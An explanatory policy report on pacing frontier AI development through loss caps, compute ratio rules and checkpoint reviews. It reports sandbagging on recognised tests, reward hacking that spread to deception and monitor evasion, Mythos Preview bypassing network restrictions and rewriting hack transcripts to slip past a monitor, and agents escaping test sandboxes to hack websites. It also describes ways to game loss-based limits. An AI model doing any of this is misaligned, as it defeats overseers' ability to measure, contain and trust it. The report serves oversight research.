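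The units are arbitrary, like degrees on a thermometer. A gain of 22 points is supposed to mean about the same anywhere on the scale, but a model that scores 149 isn't 17% more capable than one that scores 127. Different versions of the index also aren't interchangeable. According to *Epoch AI*, a note from the same set, Anthropic's internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them the company's own, and it overlaps too little with Epoch's public data for the scores to be directly comparable.

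If most of an index's tests cover programming and mathematics, a large gain in persuasion or deception barely changes the score. Averaging also hides a sudden gain in one dangerous skill when progress elsewhere is slow. A company under an index-based limit could lower a new model's score by allowing it less computing time per answer or denying it useful tools, then lift the restriction after the test. The model might also deliberately underperform if it recognized the test.

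These problems matter more for limiting models than for ranking them. A test shows that a model can do at least a certain amount, but a regulator needs to know the most it can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that current tests no longer establish that upper bound, even though companies partly justify deploying their models by pointing to upper bounds on risk. It suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved yet, which can't run out in the same way. But progress on such problems is irregular and hard to convert into a step size.

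### Anthropic's reply to OpenAI

Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Anthropic's chief science officer published a partly critical reply, along with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but finds three faults with using it as the basis for a limit.

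First, pretraining loss can't reflect anything that happens in reinforcement learning, because developers measure it before that stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists the examples. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the capability index. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
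|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, which should make it more capable, but it scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. The Chinese technology column *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) concludes that a limit on loss could allow the more capable model and block the less capable one.

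Kaplan's second objection is that technical choices, such as the tokenizer and the format of the test, can change the number. A model that can read a whole program before predicting its next line will have a lower loss than the same model shown only the last few lines. Ivanov gives the most extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, since the logarithm of a zero probability is infinite, but it can be as capable as any other.

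A subtler version of this trick would change the probabilities of only a few rare tokens. Suppose one token in every 1,000 is of a kind to which a model would normally give a 1% probability. If the developer trains the model to give such tokens a probability of 10^−20 instead, the model's loss rises by about 0.04. That is more than a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to the mathematics model, and the change would do little harm on tasks that don't need those tokens. Reviewers could catch this by choosing the test text themselves and keeping it secret, or by looking for a few tokens with implausibly low probabilities.

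The last objection is that a rule restricting pretraining will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can reward tricks that the developers never wanted. The Chinese column cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive and evaded monitoring in other situations. So a limit on loss could reduce the measured step while making the model harder to trust.

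Pachocki proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan also wants loss among the measures, but the two disagree about how much weight to give it. Kaplan would track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. oaoage adds that Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others, and that Kaplan describes the available evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

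The last two of Kaplan's measures depart from the idea that capability is one general quantity. A small overall gain could still be dangerous if it included a large gain in evading monitors, which is the kind of change that makes existing safeguards fail. Similarly, Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor AI systems deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

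How much AI speeds up research is also hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November that put the speed-up at Anthropic at perhaps two-fold. Scores for Anthropic's models began rising about twice as fast in late 2025, which is one sign of such a speed-up. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread running since 2024, points out that scores for OpenAI's models made the same jump in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

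### Loss and test scores disagree in both directions

In every pair in Kaplan's reply, reinforcement learning raises test scores while loss hardly changes. That was the pattern in 2024 and 2025. From the middle of 2024, the industry's best ECI score rose twice as fast as before, while OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat.

In 2026 the pattern reversed. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall four to ten times as fast, depending on how the trend is fitted, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of tokens to work through a problem. Test scores depend on both abilities, but loss reflects only the first. OpenAI's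 models may have improved mostly in the second ability until 2025 and mostly in the first in 2026, which would explain why the scores kept rising at about the same rate. This remains a hypothesis, and METR labels it a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

If the hypothesis is right, neither measure can substitute for the other. If a model has a much lower loss but an ordinary test score, its developer might not have trained it yet to use the knowledge it has. A few weeks of reinforcement learning could then raise its test scores sharply without any new pretraining. This fits Raschka's description of the stages, in which pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model draw on it. A reviewer who looked only at test scores would judge the step ordinary and miss the model's unused potential.

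METR thinks that Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. A step limit can still be based on loss, because it compares models from the same company, as long as the company tests both models on the same text in the same format.

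### Progress at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples show that models can improve without a lower loss, but not how fast. While working at the research group Aether, Vladimir Ivanov estimated the rate in November 2026 using open-weight models, whose base versions anyone can test.

The data cover 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and one trillion parameters. These were all the open-weight reasoning models with a known ECI score and an available base model, except for one that was too large for Ivanov's machine. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all of it newer than anything in the models' training, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. A regression then predicted the ECI score from two things:

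ECI score = constant + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, which measures the yearly gain among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so the gain at equal loss was 52% of that rate, with an interval from 35% to 75%. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changed with the type of text. This consistency across types of text partly answers another criticism from Ord, that OpenAI's curve might reflect a growing emphasis on code in training rather than a general improvement.

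If the result carried over to the leading companies, freezing loss at today's level would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks a cap could still be useful, since half speed may be better than full speed and may even be the right speed. The result is more of a problem for a step limit based on loss, because two models with identical loss released a year apart would differ by about seven points on the index, but the measured step between them would be zero.

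Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over. The companies in the data were free to improve pretraining and later training together. Under a cap, they would move people and computing power to whatever the cap didn't cover, so progress at fixed loss could be faster than 52%. It could also be slower, because developers of open-weight models can train on the answers of stronger models, and they would gain less from this if a cap held back those models too. With 19 models and 18 months of data, the regression can't separate these effects, but it does show that the gains Kaplan describes aren't limited to a few hand-picked pairs.

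### The length of task a model can finish

METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, fits a curve to the models' success rates as the tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Newsroom America puts the pace of progress at one doubling every four months.

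A step in this measure, such as from four-hour to eight-hour tasks, is easy to picture but also easy to misread. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish such tasks in minutes, fails half of them, and can't necessarily do everything an employee does in a day. Most of the tasks have a clear goal and an automatic check. A company that wanted to report a short horizon could limit the model's attempts or computing time, or base task lengths on unusually fast experts.

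The measure also gets less precise as models improve. Suppose the longest tasks in the collection take people 16 hours, and a new model completes 85% of them. Its 50% point lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 85% success rate is odds of 5.67 to 1. If each doubling of task length halves those odds, the horizon is about 91 hours, but if each doubling cuts them to a quarter, it is about 38 hours. The first figure is more than twice the second, so under a two-fold step limit, the choice of curve alone could decide whether the company had complied.

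In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure." METR responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, Newsroom America reports. But timing people on tasks that take weeks is slow and expensive, and the human times for the new long tasks are estimates. Open-ended work can't be checked automatically, so someone has to judge it.

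The models did poorly on the judged tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has improved models fastest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and it is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. A new model could double its predecessor's horizon on checkable tasks while its judgment barely improved. Whether that is a large step depends on which ability the next danger requires, and for automated AI research it may well be judgment.

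### GPT-4o and o3

The step from OpenAI's GPT-4o to its o3 is small by one measure and large by another. Pretraining loss fell by 0.002, from about 0.904 to 0.902, which is roughly one month of progress at the rate METR found for the years before 2026. But the score on Anthropic's index rose by 22 points, from 127 to 149, more than double the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, by contrast, loss fell by 0.028 but the index rose by only 10 points. A limit of 0.01 on the drop in loss would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, while a limit of 15 points on the index gain would have done the reverse.

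## Limits on how much each training run may exceed the last

Before training starts, a developer can limit the increase in capability by capping how much computation the next model will use. The simplest cap is a ratio rule, which lets the next run use at most a set multiple of the effective compute used to train an earlier, reviewed model.

### How a ratio rule works

1. The developer names a reference model, normally the most capable one that has been through a full review.
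2. The developer, or whoever oversees it, sets a ratio, r.
3. The developer trains a new model and stops when the effective compute reaches r times that of the reference model.
4. Reviewers examine the result. If they are satisfied, it becomes the new reference model. If they aren't, the old one stays, and the developer has to fix the problem within the same limit.

Because effective compute counts better algorithms, they use up part of the allowance. If the developer's methods now get m times as much out of each operation as they did for the reference model, the limit on raw compute is:

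growth in raw compute ≤ r / m

Suppose the reference model took 3 × 10^26 operations, r is 4, and the developer's algorithms have become three times as efficient since then. The new run may use at most 4/3 as much raw compute, or 4 × 10^26 operations. If efficiency has risen four-fold, the new run can be no larger than the old one, and if it has risen six-fold, the new run must be at least a third smaller. A cap on raw compute would have allowed four times the reference model's operations in every case.

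The weak point is m, which the developer estimates from small runs. If the developer puts m at 3 but the true figure is 4.5, the permitted run is a six-fold step (1.33 × 4.5). A cautious rule would use the top of the plausible range, so if the estimates range from 2 to 4.5, the developer would have to assume 4.5 and make the new run slightly smaller than the last.

The rule also has to define what counts as one training run. A developer could train the reference model's weights further, so the computation counted for the new run has to include what was used to produce those weights. Otherwise, a series of short extensions could add up to any amount of computation without breaking the limit. The rule has to cover every model that contributes to the new one, or a developer could use a huge, unreviewed model to write the training data for a smaller one that complies.

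### Compute multiples in the companies' safety frameworks

No leading company has adopted a ratio rule, but three of them once tied safety tests to multiples of effective compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) required tests for dangerous capabilities after every four-fold increase, even in the middle of a run. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) called for tests at every two-fold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) set a goal of testing at every six-fold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test every three months, to catch gains from later training and better tools.

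These multiples determined when to test a model, but did not limit how much a training run could exceed the last. Under its policy, Anthropic could train a model with 100 times the effective compute of the last, as long as it tested at 4, 16 and 64 times and found nothing alarming. After a bad result, it would have had to put stronger safeguards in place before continuing.

The multiples were calculated from how early Anthropic wanted its tests to warn that a model was becoming dangerous. It aimed for a safety buffer of six-fold effective compute. Suppose a model with effective compute C falls just short of triggering a warning. The dangerous capability should then not appear before 6C. The next test, at 4C, will trigger the warning while the model is still a 1.5-fold increase away from the danger. If Anthropic tested only at every ten-fold increase, the model could pass 6C before the next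 test.

The same reasoning offers a way to choose r. If r is smaller than the buffer, the successor to a reference model that passed its tests can't be dangerous, provided the buffer is as wide as the testers think. Its width is hard to establish because the testers have to know which weaker skills come before the dangerous one and how much computation separates them. The buffer also shrinks if reinforcement learning adds capability that isn't included in effective compute.

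All three companies later tied testing less closely to compute. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the four-fold trigger, measured from the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment, but lengthened the three-month interval to six. Version 3, from February 2026, relies mainly on a schedule, under which Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, still in force at the start of 2026, has no compute multiple. It requires tests for each new frontier model that the company plans to deploy, and for smaller updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its six-fold figure with regular tests, plus extra ones for a model that shows an exceptional increase in capability over earlier models.

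That last trigger concerns the size of a step, but the company decides what counts as "exceptional". There was a good reason for the change, since models like o1 showed that capability could jump with little change in pretraining, but it removed a number that outsiders could have checked.

### What experts endorsed and what companies did

Many experts favored gradual scaling in 2023. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues sent a survey to 92 specialists at AI companies, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports how strongly they agreed with 50 statements about what companies working toward artificial general intelligence should do. One statement was that these companies should only gradually increase the compute used in their largest training runs.

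On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 statements, including the one on gradual scaling. The most popular statements, such as those on testing for dangerous capabilities and assessing risks before deployment, had 98% support. The result for gradual scaling is limited evidence, though, because the researchers chose whom to invite and the statement gave no ratio. Someone thinking of two-fold steps and someone thinking of ten-fold steps could both agree with it.

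Published figures show how large the steps have been in practice. The table estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters active for each token in the DeepSeek models. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's compute, so its figure is an estimate by Epoch AI.

| Earlier model | Later model | Operations, earlier | Operations, later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
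| Llama 65B | Llama 2 70B | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6 |
| Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.5 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 3.2 × 10^23 | about 2.1 × 10^25 | about 67 |

A four-fold limit on raw compute would have allowed the first two steps and blocked the other three. The steps were even larger in effective compute. If algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, a common estimate for that period, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was more than 1,000-fold. A developer under a ratio rule with r = 4 would have needed six runs to cover that distance, with a review after each. OpenAI did train intermediate models, including GPT-3.5, so the actual steps were smaller than the full jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but no rule required the company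 to stop and review each one.

More recent steps have been uneven. Using OpenAI's published loss data, Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was huge, and there is a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an internal model that OpenAI hasn't released. A developer that had taken only small steps for years therefore could not assume that the next would be small.

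### OpenAI's series of common limits

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different rule in November 2026. Pachocki asked developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements." They would promise not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that watch for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers would then agree on a second limit and a second milestone. Pachocki also asked for shared ways of testing the models and of challenging the safety arguments for them before anyone first uses them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the full passage.

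Pachocki sees urgency because he expects current methods of auditing models to get worse just as new capabilities arrive. The mathematics model had a loss of 0.76, and the range where he expects those capabilities begins at 0.70. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

Altman and Brockman turned the idea into company policy eight days later. Their limits are relative to human ability, so the limits can loosen if safety methods improve or people become more capable. Constantin reports that the two want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

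The size of the steps under this plan depends on where each developer starts. If the first limit is a loss of 0.70, a company whose best model is at 0.76 can lower its loss by 0.06, while a company that has fallen behind and is still at 0.90 can lower it by 0.20 in one run, reaching a capability level at which it has never tested its own safeguards. A ratio rule would stop the second company much earlier, because its limit is set relative to that company's own reference model. Common limits are better at stopping the leaders from going too far, and the laggard's jump wouldn't matter much if that were the only danger.

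The proposals leave most of the details open. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit would be set or give a starting date. Constantin adds that Altman and Brockman don't say who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. They also don't say how far apart the limits would be. The education writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits."

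Downes is too harsh if developers do choose a number and a milestone, but the number would need to account for differences in how models split text into tokens. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Davidmanheim points out that without an adjustment, Anthropic would therefore be closer to the limit than OpenAI at the same real ability. Several OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment wasn't hard.

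The milestone is a harder problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even when it is. Developers could build a successor to chain-of-thought monitors that still misses the faults that matter. A limit with an easy milestone does little. If no one can tell whether developers have met the milestone, the limit either becomes permanent or is lifted through argument rather than evidence.

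In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project examine a simple version of the plan, in which, for at least a few months, developers train no model with a lower loss than today's models. They support it but prefer other methods. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a model could then probably build smarter systems despite the cap.

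Larsen and colleagues say that enforcement would require auditors to read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Some cases would still be ambiguous. For example, a developer might have ordinary reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, which could worsen the measured loss. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the crude tricks and the industry to amend the standard over time. They would back the standard if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki names no such party.

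### The growth limits in the draft SAFE AI Act

A government could impose limits that companies won't agree on. Three members of the US House of Representatives, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, are working on the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The discussion draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bill is one of three serious frontier AI bills before Congress, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

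A limit on yearly growth would still let a company make the whole year's increase in one training run, unless the regulator defined growth as the increase from one model to the next.

The sponsors haven't publicly settled on a unit, rate or reference model for growth limits. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but it doesn't mention growth limits. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

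Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at its 2026 rate, it would drop by about 0.23 in that time, as much as it did from GPT-3.5 to the mathematics model. So the regulator would choose its first reference model from a generation that doesn't exist yet.

### When a cap stores up a later jump

The best-known objection to limits on training is that they create an overhang. Chips and training methods keep improving while a cap is in force. If the cap then ends suddenly, developers can use all of these improvements at once in one enormous run, which on this view would produce a larger jump in capability than any the cap had prevented.

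AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* breaks the objection into two conditions, both of which must hold for a cap to cause a jump in capabilities. The cap has to end suddenly, or a developer has to evade it, and progress has to be able to catch up with where it would have been without the cap. There is no jump if the cap stays in force and developers comply with it. If the cap ends and progress resumes at its old pace, the cap has only delayed progress by as long as it lasted.

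A simple model shows how much is at stake. Let p be the number of doublings of effective compute that developers could achieve each year, q the number that the cap allows, and t the length of the cap in years. If developers can recover a fraction f of what they missed, the jump when the cap ends is:

jump = 2^(f × (p − q) × t)

The table assumes that developers could achieve four doublings a year, as in the earlier example of 16-fold annual growth, and that the cap ends suddenly after three years.

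| Cap | Growth under the cap | Jump with full catch-up | Jump with half catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at today's level | None | 4,096-fold | 64-fold |
| Rises two doublings a year | 64-fold | 64-fold | 8-fold |
| Rises three doublings a year | 512-fold | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |

The rising caps build up much less overhang, because developers use part of their progress as they go. They also slow development less. A cap that rises almost as fast as developers could advance without it creates hardly any overhang and hardly any delay.

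The size of f is uncertain. AI Impacts thinks catch-up would be partial, and gives several reasons to doubt that it would be full. Developers learn from each run, so a run of 10^28 operations goes better if they did one of 10^27 the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investment and useful data, and speed up research. A cap limits all of these, so p itself would be lower than without the cap.

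If the commentator gw is right that OpenAI applied two years of pretraining improvements at once, developers can catch up a good deal. But no rule had limited OpenAI, so it could experiment on large models throughout those two years. Developers under a strict cap might catch up less.

The resource that accumulates depends on what the rule restricts. Under a cap on loss, Larsen and colleagues worry most about algorithms, because researchers could keep discovering methods that they weren't allowed to use at full scale. Those methods can leak, and a thief or a company that broke the agreement could then make up for the delayed progress very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms as well as the training runs. Somewhat less unused progress would accumulate under Pachocki's version than under a cap on all capabilities, because his version lets developers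 continue to improve models after pretraining.

But the alternatives also leave companies with capacity they could later use to speed up. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. In their illustration, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and gives most of the rest to customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion," a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. The cap would slow the discovery of new algorithms, but the company would still have the chips and could switch them back to capability research in an afternoon.

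Larsen and colleagues answer that an overhang is harmful on balance only if the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time does good. That depends on when the fast period comes. AI Impacts argues that time is more valuable close to the arrival of the most dangerous models, when researchers know what those models look like and have better tools to study them. A cap that slowed progress for two years now but led to a rush through that later period would be harmful on balance. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the essayist Anton Leicht similarly calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position, but he sees more sense in choosing a pace.

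The way a cap ends therefore matters as much as its level. AI Impacts notes that a cap could end suddenly if, for example, it expires, a court strikes it down, or a foreign rival's breakthrough alarms the government into repealing it. It advises policymakers to plan for what follows, and suggests a ceiling that rises gradually or one tied to safety audits. OpenAI's common limits are of the second kind, but they could still allow a large jump if a milestone took years to reach and the next limit was much higher.

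The limit under a ratio rule rises by design, and stored algorithms count toward it when a developer uses them. In the worst case in the table, developers have 12 stored doublings after three years at a fixed ceiling. If a four-fold ratio rule replaced the ceiling, each run could use two doublings, so developers would need at least six reviewed runs to use up the store. In practice they would need more, because new progress keeps arriving. With one reviewed run per quarter, they could use eight doublings a year while adding four, so the backlog would last three years.

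The ratio rule protects only while it is in force. If a government repealed it halfway through, developers could take the remaining six doublings in a single 64-fold step.

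## Reviewing a model at intermediate points in its training

A developer can also divide one training run into several steps by testing the unfinished model at set points and continuing only if the results are good enough. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an early proposal for this, written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It recommended testing weaker models before a large run to forecast that run's results, then testing for dangerous capabilities and misalignment at regular intervals during the run. The developer would pause the run if the results were worrying enough.

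For each review, the developer saves a checkpoint and briefly trains a copy of it to follow instructions and use tools. Testers compare the copy's capabilities with those of the reference model and look for signs of misalignment. If the gain is within the limit and the safeguards still work, the main run continues from the saved checkpoint, which becomes the new reference model. Otherwise the developer changes the training, goes back to an earlier checkpoint or stops.

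Reviewing a 16-fold training run at each doubling divides it into four two-fold steps. This works only if each checkpoint gets a full review, not just a few automated tests.

### When the reviews fall

Suppose a run lasts 160 days, proceeds at a constant rate and ends with 16 times the effective compute of the reference model. It draws level with the reference model on day 10. The reviews then come on these days:

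| Effective compute, relative to the reference model | Day | Days since the previous review (or the start) | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 20 | 20 | 12.5% |
| 4× | 40 | 20 | 25% |
| 8× | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| 16× | 160 | 80 | 100% |

If the developer holds a review each time effective compute grows by a factor of r, the last step takes up 1 − 1/r of the training run. This is half the run for doublings and three quarters for four-fold steps.

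Reviews spaced evenly in time would fit a two-fold limit poorly. With a review every 40 days, the model would reach 4×, 8×, 12× and 16× at the four reviews. The first step would be four-fold, well over the limit, while the last two would be only 1.5-fold and 1.33-fold. The developer would miss a needed review early in the run and hold an unnecessary one near the end.

The calculation works for pretraining, where computation is a fair guide to progress, but reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability with little extra computation. During reinforcement learning, a developer could run quick automated tests on frequent checkpoints and hold a full review whenever the score rises by a set amount. A review at every five-point gain on Anthropic's index would have meant three reviews during the 15.5-point step from GPT-4o to o1.

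### What an unfinished model doesn't show

A raw checkpoint often performs much worse than the model it could become. It has learned only to continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers also usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights toward the end of pretraining, which improves the model, and a checkpoint from the middle of the run lacks that improvement. Testers therefore need the duplicate with its extra training.

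If the training needed to prepare a duplicate uses a tenth of the computation spent up to that point, the duplicates at 2×, 4× and 8× together use 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.4 times the reference model's effective compute, or about 9% of the full run.

Even then, the duplicate will have had much less reinforcement learning than a finished model, so comparing the two makes the increase in capability look too small. A fairer comparison is with a checkpoint of the reference model that has had the same short course of reinforcement learning. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a new language model, uses a simple version of this method. It compares checkpoints from a middle stage of training with one another and doesn't treat their scores as a measure of absolute performance. Accuracy on the MMLU exam rose by 11 points to 65.7% by training step 12,288, but by only 1.3 more points by step 16,800. Such comparisons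 show how fast a model is improving, but the developer still has to estimate how much the remaining training will add.

Behavior can change late in training too. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes evaluations during training runs, o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 2% of cases at first and in over 20% by a later point in its reinforcement learning. A clean result from an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about the final model, but it gives reviewers a baseline. If a model behaves better in late tests but also mentions being tested ten times as often, they have reason to distrust the improvement.

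Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes another late change. Near the end of training, the model began a card puzzle in understandable language but, in most long attempts, drifted into a jumble of invented jargon, symbols and emojis. In such cases, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning might work well on an early checkpoint and fail on a later one.

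### Whether to stop while the tests run

The developer has to decide what to do with its chips during each review. If each review takes seven days and the chips sit idle during the three reviews before the end, the 160-day run takes 21 days (13%) longer.

If training continues during the review instead of pausing, the developer loses work only when a bad result makes it return to the checkpoint. If that happens after one review in ten, the average loss is 0.7 days of training per review, a tenth of the time lost by waiting. But the model keeps improving during the review, so by the time the results for the 2× checkpoint arrive, the run has reached 2.7×, 35% past the checkpoint. To have results by 2×, the developer would have to save the checkpoint on day 13, at 1.3×, and forecast how the model will change by 2×.

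Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers who pause training lend the idle chips to other useful projects. They also advise against promising customers or investors a particular model by a particular date, since that makes it harder to pause.

Stopping for a review makes more sense during reinforcement learning than during pretraining, because continuing is more dangerous. A model in pretraining only predicts text, while one in reinforcement learning may run programs and use a network. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic offered only to selected partners, reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of its training episodes. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes, and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut through its task. At those rates, a million episodes would include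 about 500 attempts and 100 successes.

Reviewers can also use transcripts from reinforcement learning as evidence without stopping the run. Anthropic had other models summarize several hundred thousand of Mythos Preview's training transcripts and flag suspicious behavior for researchers to read. In a separate risk update, Anthropic reports that a key part of this monitoring caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. But when Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts of hacks that the monitor had reliably caught, about 40% of them fell below the alarm threshold. The model had up to 50 attempts at each transcript and received feedback from the monitor. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models to evade the monitor.

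Testing a dangerous checkpoint can cause the accident that the review was supposed to prevent if the test environment doesn't contain the model. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test environment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that an AI in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records.

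### What to do after a bad result

Shevlane and colleagues say a developer can respond to a worrying test result by studying its cause, changing the training data or methods, or settling for a smaller or weaker model. They warn against changes that merely improve the model's scores on the available tests.

Fixing a problem by going back to an earlier checkpoint can mean giving up much of what the model has learned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined this in models that became misaligned during extra training on a narrow subject. In its medical experiments, 11 models had a checkpoint that still counted as safe. Stopping there would have kept an average of 39% of the total improvement in loss, with a range from 4% to 72%. None of the 11 could have kept 90% of it and stayed safe. These were short fine-tuning runs, so the percentages don't carry over to a frontier run. But the experiments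 do show that loss can keep improving while behavior gets worse, so developers need separate alignment tests during training.

Changing the method and trying again makes a developer more likely to end up with a misaligned model that the tests missed. Suppose half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, and the tests catch 80% of those and never fail a good one. A developer that gives up after a failed test ends up with an undetected misaligned model 10% of the time. A developer that keeps retraining until a model passes ends up with one 17% of the time (0.1 / 0.6), because every new attempt is another chance for a misaligned model to pass. The risk is higher still if the developer adjusts the training to suit the tests.

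Anthropic tries to avoid this by keeping its main alignment tests and monitors separate from the work of fixing faults. When one of them finds a problem, staff build a simple new test that recreates it and use that test to judge possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third set of situations. The original tests can then still provide independent evidence, though it becomes less independent each time their results influence training.

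### The European Union's code

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose. A trigger point may depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access to the model, among other things. If the results are worrying, the company tests more widely or in greater depth, or carries out a full risk assessment. Whatever the results, it must complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the market.

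The company has to describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework. The EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy, so it can object to a schedule with too few reviews. The code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

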